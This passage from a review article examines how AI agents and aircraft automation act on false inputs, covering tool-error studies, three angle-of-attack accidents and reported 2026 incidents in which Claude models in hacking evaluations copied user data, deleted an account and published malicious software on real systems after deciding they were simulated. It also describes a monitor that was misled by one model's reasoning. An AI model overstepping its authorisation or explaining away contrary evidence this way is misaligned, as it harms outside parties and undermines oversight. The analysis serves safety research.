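Errors were more dangerous when they looked normal, as with the thermometer program that allowed for a broken sensor. Agents adopted the executor's wrong number 56% of the time when it kept the right sign and 15% of the time when the sign was reversed. They also adopted wrong results more often for logarithms (57%) than for additions (13%), which a model can more easily check without a tool. Even so, agents gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor, in about one case in eight.

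In web search, models adopted the false answer 60% of the time for facts that never change and 77% of the time for facts that change quickly, but the override rate stayed close to 55% for both. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit.

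No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted 5% of the plausible errors from the code executor but 68% of those from web search. Larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool.

Yang and colleagues also gave plausible search errors to four stronger models, using 90 of the questions:

| Model | Received the false answer | Adoption rate | Override rate |
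|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did better than the average of the original 14, but the results cannot be used to rank them. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%. The models also received the false answer on different sets of questions, and a model that searches only when it is unsure will receive more of its false answers on questions it knows little about. The override rates are based on a single attempt without the tool, so some of the displaced answers may have been lucky guesses.

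Errors reduced accuracy more in tasks that combined tools. Six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They were right more than 98% of the time when both tools worked, but only 20% to 26% of the time when both returned errors.

### Why adoption does not prove a mistake

A tool is meant to supply what the model does not know, so an agent that never adopted anything from its tools would have no use for them. Suppose a model answers 55% of questions correctly from memory, close to the average in the search experiment, and that a search tool is right 95% of the time. Assume that their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the search tool are

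(0.95 × 0.45) / (0.05 × 0.55) ≈ 16 to 1

An agent that knew only these averages should side with the tool whenever the two disagree. It would be right 95% of the time in ordinary use, but its adoption rate would be 100% in an experiment where every result is false.

The override rate partly addresses this problem by excluding questions that the model cannot answer. It shows that the tool made the final answer worse, which adoption alone does not. But the agent can't tell which of its remembered answers are correct, so a sensible policy may still replace a correct answer with a false one. On questions like the one about Laika, a model might be right 99.9% of the time. The same calculation then gives odds of about 53 to 1 in favour of memory, and an agent that still follows the search tool is making a mistake. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how reliable the agent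 should have considered its own answer.

Being right in two of three attempts is a weak test of that. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly will pass about 65% of the time. The problem is worst in an additional experiment by Yang and colleagues, where agents answered four-option questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read. The override rate was 92%, the highest in the study. But without the sub-agent's report, the models averaged 40% accuracy, where random guessing would give 25%. Many of the correct answers that agents abandoned must therefore have been lucky guesses, and an agent should give up a guess when a sub-agent that has read the document contradicts it.

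Stronger evidence of misplaced trust comes from a comparison that presented the same false number in two ways. Six models adopted the number in 40.2% of cases when it came from the code executor, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied it in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to use, so the label "tool result" may not explain the whole gap. With search results and summaries, the models adopted false information about as often when it came from the user as when it came from a tool.

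A more capable agent does not necessarily judge a tool better. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents adopted almost all of its output, and those built on stronger language models did so more completely, even though they had better alternatives of their own.

### Whether a false result is worse than none

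Both rates leave out how the agent would have done if the tool had returned nothing. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with the same prompt under three conditions, in which the tool returned the right evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence about the task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from pages the agent had not asked for.

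The last column of the table is calculated from the scores. It gives the share of tasks with misleading evidence above which the agent would do better with no evidence at all:

(right − none) / (right − misleading)

| Task and model | Right evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
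| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. GPT-4o scored higher without the tool than Qwen2.5-7B did, so it gained less from good evidence and lost more from bad evidence. The tool therefore had to be more reliable to be worth using with GPT-4o.

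The break-even shares are based on the assumption that a tool misleads the agent either throughout a task or not at all. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches worked normally, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below its normal result. A low score also does not prove that the agent believed something false, because an agent that says it could not find the answer scores badly too.

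### Doubts that did not reach the answer

Some models noticed that a result was wrong and repeated it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning of six models in runs where the models adopted a plausible error. Two Qwen models provided full reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers. In the code executor runs, 88% of one model's traces and 96% of the other's mentioned a conflict, and 73% and 64% contained the correct value, but the final answers still gave the wrong number.

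A model can write the correct value in its trace without accepting it as correct. A model that doesn't trust its own arithmetic might reasonably use the executor's number, just as the agent in the calculation above favored the search tool. Failing to tell the user about the conflict is harder to justify. Across the search and code executor tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content included a warning to the user, and most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%.

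The traces are less complete for the other models. GPT and Gemini provided only summaries of their reasoning, and the two Gemini models had readable summaries for only 8 of the 289 code executor runs in which they adopted an error. A language model labelled the traces, using a definition of conflict that included remarks about rounding and formatting. People who checked its labels on 394 search traces agreed with 88% of them, and the model tended to find conflicts that they did not.

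Yang and colleagues found a related signal inside three models. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity just after the first result from the code executor, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the number. The classifier separated correct from altered results almost perfectly. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the error, but this does not show that the models could use it when choosing an answer.

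### What reduced adoption

The researchers added one of three instructions to the prompt: to compare results with what the agent already knew, to investigate conflicts with a different tool call, or to report conflicts to the user. Each cell below gives accuracy when the tool worked, followed by the adoption rate for plausible errors, averaged over six models.

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Investigate | Report |
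|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false results the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject correct information. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with a working search tool fell from 91% to 72%. Telling agents to investigate conflicts had almost none of this side effect, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Follow-up searches in their search test could not return the correct answer, so this instruction may help more in practice, when an agent can check an unaltered source.

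Labels on the search results had a smaller effect, even when the prompt told the agent to consider them. Marking every result as low reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Adoption was 71.5% with a numerical reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% with 0.95. If the agents had read 0.10 as the chance that a result was correct, they should have trusted their own knowledge on most questions they could answer. The source's name mattered little, with adoption at 72.2% for results labelled Reuters and 71.1% for those labelled X.

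Further training gave inconsistent results. The best method was to train models to prefer responses that resisted a false result over responses that adopted it. This lowered the adoption rate in all three models, by at most 4.7 percentage points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful resistance raised its adoption rate from 69% to 79%. The researchers used only 64 such examples, so a larger training effort might work better.

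They also directly pushed the models' internal activity towards the pattern that followed an altered result. A small push lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on altered results from 23% to 29%. In Gemma-4-31B, the same push lowered adoption by 3 points but cut accuracy from 17% to 7%, so the model mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. A strong push reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption to 3%, but its accuracy with a correct tool fell from 100% to 10%. Lower adoption therefore helps little unless the agent also gives more correct answers.

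### False content and misleading structure

An agent can also go wrong by following misleading tool results. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in deliberately manipulated environments and measured two kinds of failure in more than 11,000 runs.

In the tests of false content, agents judged factual claims after reading ten retrieved passages, up to five of which were false. The drift rate is the share of verdicts that were wrong, leaving out runs in which the agent gave no verdict. It averaged 8% with no false passages, 40% with one, 56% with three and 58% with five, so most of the increase came with the first false passage.

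In the tests of misleading structure, agents followed references through a database of scientific papers, some of them fake. The entry rate is the share of runs in which an agent visited at least one fake paper. In those runs, typically about half of the agent's visits were to fake papers. An agent could waste effort on these visits without adopting any false claim.

The table gives the drift rate when five of the ten passages were false. The researchers tested the lower five models later, on a smaller set of tasks.

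| Model | Drift rate | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of resistance are independent. A classifier they trained to predict failures in one kind of test scored between 0.55 and 0.58 on the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They explain that the two tests involve different decisions. An agent reading a false passage has to judge a claim, and the wording of the passage helped to predict whether it failed. An agent following references has to decide where to look next, and its pattern of tool calls was the better predictor.

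The classifier result concerns the features of individual runs, and the comparison between models is less clear. In each half of the table, the two models with the lowest drift rates also have the two lowest entry rates. With only five models in each half, that could be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that resistance to the two problems is unrelated. A good result on false content is still not enough, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate of all and visited fake papers in more than half of its runs.

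An agent can also appear to resist false tool results because it hardly uses the tools. Llama's entry rate of 5.6% is misleading because the model used the database enough to be at risk in only 8 of 450 runs, and it visited a fake paper in 7 of those 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate doubles to 51% if one counts only the runs in which it followed references.

### False readings from a power grid

The experiments above infer a language model's beliefs from its answers because researchers can't observe them directly. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) used an agent that stores its belief as a probability distribution, which they could read at every step. The agent used hourly data from 2019 and 2020 to track electricity demand in Germany and adjust generation.

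The agent uses active inference, a method that treats both learning and acting as ways to reduce a single quantity called free energy. To learn, the agent chooses a belief that explains the latest reading without moving further from its earlier expectations than the reading warrants. A surprising reading therefore moves the estimate only part of the way toward the reading, as in the thermometer example.

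For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts (MW) to every reading. They chose this offset, about 1.5 times the agent's usual error of 403 MW, to be large enough to matter but not obviously wrong. The agent's estimate moved further from its normal course at every step and was 490 MW off by the tenth. It recovered within three steps after the true readings returned, which did not require the agent to detect the fault. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the estimate would have returned to normal if the offset had continued.

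Raval and colleagues had a separate language model explain the agent's action to a human operator in one sentence at each step, and tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini. None of the 30 explanations for the ten steps with false readings questioned the readings or recommended checking them. At the last step, the false reading was 52,780 MW and the true demand was 52,180 MW. GPT-4o described the agent's decision to increase generation as a routine response to rising demand.

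It is unclear how much the explaining models could have noticed. At that last step, the false reading was 480 MW above the forecast of 52,300 MW, only slightly more than the agent's usual error. Each model saw one step at a time, which hid the steady drift. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen its action and told the model to focus on practical implications, "not the math". The researchers tested only one size of error and did not compare the models with a simple statistical alarm. If such an alarm would also have missed the offset, the result is only weak evidence about language models. The researchers suggest giving the explaining model a second, independent estimate of demand, but did not test this.

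### How injected errors differ from natural ones

An adoption rate measures how agents respond to errors but not how often errors occur. Yang and colleagues made the relevant result false in every run. *Bench2Robust* (2026) makes 40% of tool calls faulty and describes this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates. Natural errors can also be common, at least in difficult fields. *RSure-Agent* (2026), which studied agents that analyse satellite and aerial images, reports error rates of 22.7%, 41.3% and 39.8% for tool results on three benchmarks. The tools did not flag any of these errors, and the agents often carried them forward. These rates come from specialised image tools, so they do not show how often a web search or a calculator is wrong.

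The way researchers inject errors can also distort comparisons between agents. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) points out that if every tool call has the same chance of being faulty, agents that make more calls will encounter more faults. If that chance is 40%, making five independent calls instead of one raises the chance of meeting at least one fault to 92%, so an agent may look less reliable only because it checked more. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) separates agents that adopt a false result without checking from those that adopt it after a check.

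Injected errors may also be more convincing than natural ones. Yang and colleagues had a language model blend each false answer into the search results and remove the correct answer. On the real web, an outdated page often appears next to a current one, and the contradiction gives the agent a reason to look further. Zhan and colleagues found that false passages in a neutral news style caused more wrong verdicts (55%) than informal, hesitant ones (37%). *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) takes its types of error from logs of real use, which makes them more natural, but generates deliberately challenging examples of each.

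Language models also scored many of the answers. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, the model judge agreed with the majority of three people on 197 of 200 answers, and all three of its mistakes were missed adoptions. The summaries were harder to score. The three people gave three different labels to 29 of the 155 summaries they checked, and the researchers excluded these when calculating the judge's 94% agreement. On the other 126, the judge missed 5 of 30 adoptions and wrongly reported 2. The adoption rates for the sub-agent are therefore less certain than those for the code executor, where a program compared the final number with the correct and altered values.

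## Accidents and incidents in which machines acted on false inputs

Researchers who inject a false tool result know in advance what is wrong, but accident investigators have to work it out from recordings. Their reports can show that a failure is possible and how a wrong reading led to harm, but not how often such failures happen, because wrong readings that do no harm usually go unreported.

The three aircraft cases below involve conventional automation, which follows rules written by engineers rather than learned from data, so investigators could identify which rule accepted the false reading. The later cases involve language models, which have no such written rule. Their developer had to infer the reasons for their actions from what they wrote and how they behaved in replays.

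All three aircraft errors involved the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Small vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure the angle. When the reading is too high, the flight computers may push the nose down, so a falsely high reading can put a safely flying aircraft into a dive.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth abruptly pitched down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

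Three units supplied the computers with the angle of attack and other flight data. Unit 1 had begun to send spikes, which were brief false values, probably because it labelled the value of one quantity as another. The unit marked the spikes as valid, so they were silent errors. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

The computers normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If either angle moved too far from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a deviation lasted more than 1 second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they used the next average without comparing it with unit 3's angle.

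These rules work if every fault is either a single short spike or a lasting error, because a short spike is over before the hold ends and a lasting error has already led to rejection by then. But unit 1 sent one short spike and then another that was present just as the hold ended. The table follows the scenario Airbus used to reproduce the first dive in a simulation.

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
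|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spikes | Normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the 1.2-second hold | Spike that ends within 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| When the hold ends | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

When the angle appeared to be 26°, the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to push the nose down. The captain pulled back, but his controls had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

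If the computers had used the median, the spike would have had almost no effect. Airbus didn't use it because the sensors for units 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft, so both can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways through the air. The median would then be wrong even if sensor 1 on the left were right. The design Airbus chose reduced this risk but relied more heavily on unit 1.

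Redundant computers did not help either. Each had two channels that performed the same calculation, using software that separate teams had written from one specification. The channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, and during the first dive they disagreed enough to trigger a fault message. Another computer took over, but it applied the same rule to the same data, which led to the second dive.

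Unit 1 had flagged its own inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid. This was further evidence of a fault, but the computers assessed those data separately from the angle of attack. The captain saw that his speed and altitude displays were fluctuating while the first officer's displays and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by the steady ones.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for this fault, then redesigned how the computers process the angle. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, changed the unit's self-tests to make them more likely to detect the fault.

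The ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. It judged that the design had met the certification limit for a failure of this severity, one in 10 million hours. These figures give a best estimate of about one in 28 million hours, which meets the limit. But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, and the upper end is twice the limit.

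### Lufthansa Flight 1829

When Airbus designed the A330, it considered what would happen if two sensors failed in the same way and outvoted a correct one. According to the ATSB, Airbus judged such a double failure "extremely improbable", a category for events rarer than once in a billion flight hours. An estimate that low is credible only if the sensors fail independently.

On 5 November 2014, two sensors failed together on an Airbus A321 after take-off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to BFU (2015), an interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° and sensor 2 at 4.6° as the aircraft climbed through cold air. Both readings were plausible, and at first they were roughly correct. Airbus attributed the fault to freezing, although an examination of the sensors found no contamination or defect that explained it.

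The stuck readings became dangerous as the aircraft flew faster, because the stall protection activates at a lower angle at higher speeds. About seven minutes after the sensors stuck, that threshold had dropped to 4.2°, while the computers were calculating an angle of 4.5°. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection activated at once and pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled his control all the way back and levelled off about 4,000 feet below the original height.

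When the dive began, the computers still classed the third sensor as valid but weren't using it. The calculation used only sensors 1 and 2 as long as they passed the consistency check, so sensor 3, which was correct, had no influence on the command that started the dive. About a minute later, the computers rejected sensor 3 because its reading had moved too far from the others.

The fault system made the problem harder to diagnose because its message named sensor 3. About half an hour after the dive, the crew switched off the unit connected to that sensor, but this changed nothing. Technicians on the ground had received all three readings in an automatic message, and they eventually suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Almost an hour after the dive began, the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2. This disabled the stall protection, so the captain no longer had to hold his control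 back to keep the aircraft level.

The aircraft's other instruments provided enough information for a rough check of the angle-of-attack sensors. During the dive, the nose pointed 3.5° below the horizon. The aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute at an estimated 410 knots, which put its flight path about 5.5° below the horizon. The difference, about 2°, approximates the real angle of attack if the air itself is not rising or sinking, but the frozen sensors were still reporting about 4.5°. Their unchanging readings were another warning sign, as with the stuck thermometer.

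In December 2014, Airbus and the European regulator told crews to deactivate the protection by switching off two of the three units if this happened again. EASA's *ATA 34 Navigation* (2015), a later directive from that regulator, called for replacing certain angle-of-attack sensors. The US Department of Transportation published a similar rule that also required inspections and heating tests. These measures made it less likely that two sensors would freeze and gave crews a remedy if they did.

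### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a control function called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a reading from only one of them could trigger MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

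On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21° too high. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee traced this to a calibration error during an earlier repair. MCAS treated the reading as correct and pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter it with a switch, but MCAS acted again a few seconds later because the reading was still high. A different crew had experienced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the motor MCAS used.

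On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor jumped to about 75° shortly after take-off, while the right one stayed near 15°. Ethiopian investigators attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, and American investigators attributed it to a probable bird strike. Under either explanation, the same control rule used the false reading.

Boeing had accepted relying on one sensor partly because it expected pilots to recognise and counter an unwanted activation quickly. The Indonesian report criticised that assumption. It also found that a message meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on the Lion Air aircraft, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display.

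In November 2020, American regulators approved a redesign in which the software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5° or more. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which is wrong, so the safe response is to stop acting on either. The software also allows MCAS to activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits how far it can move the stabilizer so that pilots can overcome it with the control column.

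### Tests that were connected to the real internet

In several incidents in 2026, the false input was an instruction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tests their hacking skills with exercises in which a model has to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three models had gained access to real organisations' systems during such tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment in September.

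According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew this at the time. The prompts also didn't list which systems belonged to the exercise, so a model could assume that anything it could reach was a legitimate target.

| Model | Contrary evidence | Interpretation | Conduct |
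|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A working website with real users, belonging to a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | Copied user data and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted an account. No run stopped because the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Real internet domains, genuine security certificates and outside computers that reacted to its actions | An elaborate simulation | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
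| An internal research model | Genuine certificates and, later, the name of a real company | A sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised the company | Entered one outside system, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Computers that looked unrelated to the exercise | Part of the exercise | Tried eight times to abandon the task, but also entered an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's data |

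Mythos 5 came close to recognising early on that it was on the real internet. It wrote that something about a public software registry's checks on new accounts "smells like the REAL internet", and in its next step it noted that, if so, publishing its software there would be a real attack and unacceptable. It decided that it was probably in a simulation and published the software. According to Anthropic's July report, its reasons included genuine certificate authorities that it did not recognise and a system date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners later installed the software, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

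The research model investigated much more carefully. After its assigned target shut down automatically, it reasoned at length and tested whether the internet it could reach was real. Some results were ambiguous, such as replies that seemed too fast to have come from a distant server. It concluded that it was in a complete replica and that neighbouring computers were targets for other participants.

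Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, so it did not make this mistake. But it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the company's site was reachable from the exercise and had a matching name. The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption and never described its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the fourth in a set of runs that this review had missed. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The four incidents account for seven known runs. Dividing seven by either total would not show how often a model acts on a false premise of this kind, because most of the runs in those totals did not combine a false statement about the internet, an open connection and a task that the model could not finish by legitimate means.

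### Dismissing true evidence because of a false premise

The aircraft computers accepted false readings, whereas Mythos 5 and the research model rejected true observations because the observations conflicted with a premise these models relied on.

When a reliable source says that a machine is offline, it isn't always wrong to discount a single sign to the contrary, which may be a coincidence or a deliberate part of the test. Anthropic pointed out in July that such tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic website is weak evidence that the internet connection is real.

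Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being online, contrary to its prompt. It then sees a sign that is 20 times more probable on the real internet than in a simulation. The probability rises to only about 2%, so the model is right to keep accepting the prompt's premise for now. A second, equally strong independent sign raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%. If the model instead explains away each sign separately and returns to 1 in 1,000 before the next, the probability never gets above 2%.

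A model can also keep believing it is in a simulation by imagining a more elaborate one. Suppose it starts with a probability of 98.9% for an ordinary simulation, 1% for a connection left open by mistake and 0.1% for a complete replica of the internet. It then sees things that no ordinary simulation would contain. The two remaining explanations predict them equally well, so the odds stay at 10 to 1 in favor of the open connection, and the probability that the internet is real is now about 91%. These figures are only illustrative, but leaving a connection open is a common kind of mistake, whereas a copy of the whole internet would be extraordinary. The research model's replica theory fitted much of what it saw, but a configuration error was much more likely.

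Anthropic suggests that its models, when unsure, may wrongly lean towards thinking they are in a simulation, because many of their training environments are simulations and that answer was usually right in training.

To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the surrounding context and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only three results (1%) as signs of the real internet, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the remaining 27%. For the research model's period of testing, the figures were 66% out of context and 31% in context.

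These comparisons somewhat overstate the bias. The separate copies were asked a direct question, while the original model was working on its task. The copies also had not read the statement that there was no internet access, and that statement would rightly make any reader more sceptical. The gap therefore shows that context changed how the models read the evidence, but part of that change may have been reasonable.

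The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is harder to defend, because the model became more certain of its premise as it saw more evidence against it. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250 of about 1,880, after it had seen considerably more of the real internet, the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the software.

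### How far the false premise excuses the conduct

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' aims or judgement. It said the models had "arguably reasonably" believed that the real systems were simulated, but it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone.

In September it withdrew much of this defence. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now attributed their behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, which it defined as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. It still regarded the configuration error as the immediate cause, and found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

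Anthropic based its new view on a closer reading of the models' written reasoning, their answers to follow-up questions, an analysis of their internal activity, and experiments in which it edited the transcripts and let the models continue. These experiments most directly test the excuse that Mythos 5 acted only because it thought the internet was simulated. If that were true, evidence against the belief should have restrained it. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, regardless of the evidence it had.

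When the output included a line identifying the host as on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish. Removing all doubt changed the model's conduct, so the false premise did matter. But the model seems to have needed near certainty that a target was real before it would stop, whereas a cautious agent would have stopped unless it was nearly certain that the target was not real. When Mythos 5 admitted some risk of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it reduced or stopped its actions in only 7% of cases and withdrew the admission in 56%.

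The premise that mattered for Opus 4.7 was that it had permission. Adding a record that the company had existed for years only reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the site from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the site. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the model from acting against the site completely. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had. It had the information it needed to reject its assumption, but had almost never considered whether the attack was authorised.

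In July, the research model had looked like the most encouraging case because it stopped without being prompted. But in replays from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This rose to 100% when its reasoning began with a statement that the company was real, and fell to zero when the company's name was changed to a fictional one. The real name was therefore necessary for the model to stop, but usually not enough. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model an explicit way to end an impossible task without penalty. Once its assigned target had disappeared, the model took that option every time within four turns. The pressure to finish may therefore have done as much harm as the false statement about the internet.

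These experiments are limited because edited transcripts differ from the original situation, most replays covered only a few steps, and language models graded many of the results. Anthropic is less confident in the replays than in what the models wrote at the time and their answers afterwards. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations.

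Anthropic also made both judgements itself, about models it built. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR will have access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

The false premise could also mislead the systems meant to catch such behaviour. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 transcript, the program flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

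Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and new tests that imitate the incidents. In one of the new tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The results show that the newer models act less aggressively than Mythos 5 in a simulation, but can't show whether they would recognise the real internet.

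### Which inputs were beyond question

Each of these systems had checks, but at least one input escaped them at the decisive moment.

| Case | Input that the system relied on without an effective check | What could have challenged it |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | The first average after a 1.2-second hold | A comparison with unit 3 at that moment |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Two sensors that agreed | Their lack of variation, or an angle calculated from pitch and flight path |
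| Boeing 737 MAX | One sensor | The sensor on the other side |
| Anthropic's tests | The claim that there was no internet access, or the assumption that every reachable system was a permitted target | A check of the network from outside the test, or a question to the operators |

All three aircraft already carried the information that could have exposed the error, so another sensor would have helped little unless the designers had also changed the rule for combining sensor readings. A majority vote would have exposed the fault on the Qantas aircraft, where the other two units were right, but the Lufthansa aircraft needed a check from a different kind of measurement because the majority was wrong.

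Making a system more suspicious of unusual inputs would have helped on the Qantas aircraft, where the strange reading was false, but not in Anthropic's tests, where the strange observations were true and the familiar statement in the prompt was false. To handle both kinds of error, a system must be able to count evidence against any input, including those its designers consider reliable.

Almost anything the models saw through the connection could, in principle, have been part of a very good simulation, so a model that kept assuming it was in one could not have found out otherwise by browsing more. The people running the tests could have found out whether the connection was real by checking every route to the internet before they began. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

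A clearer prompt would also have helped, but perhaps only briefly. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it had just read a reminder of the permitted targets, but only 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old. Anthropic's tests ran for 10 to 34 hours with nobody replying to the models. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop when its target became unreachable, but the command for abandoning the task did not work.

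## Audits of labels and answer keys treated as correct

Developers often assume that answer keys are correct, too. A single error, such as a picture of steam labeled "fire", can mislead a model during training and lower the test score of a model that answers correctly.

In training, a model gives each possible label a probability, and the training program adjusts the model to make the label in the key more probable. A common measure of the model's error on one example is

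loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the label in the key)

This formula does not include the true label. For the picture of steam mislabelled as fire, a model that gives fire a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and a model that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours the second model, which mistakes the steam for fire.

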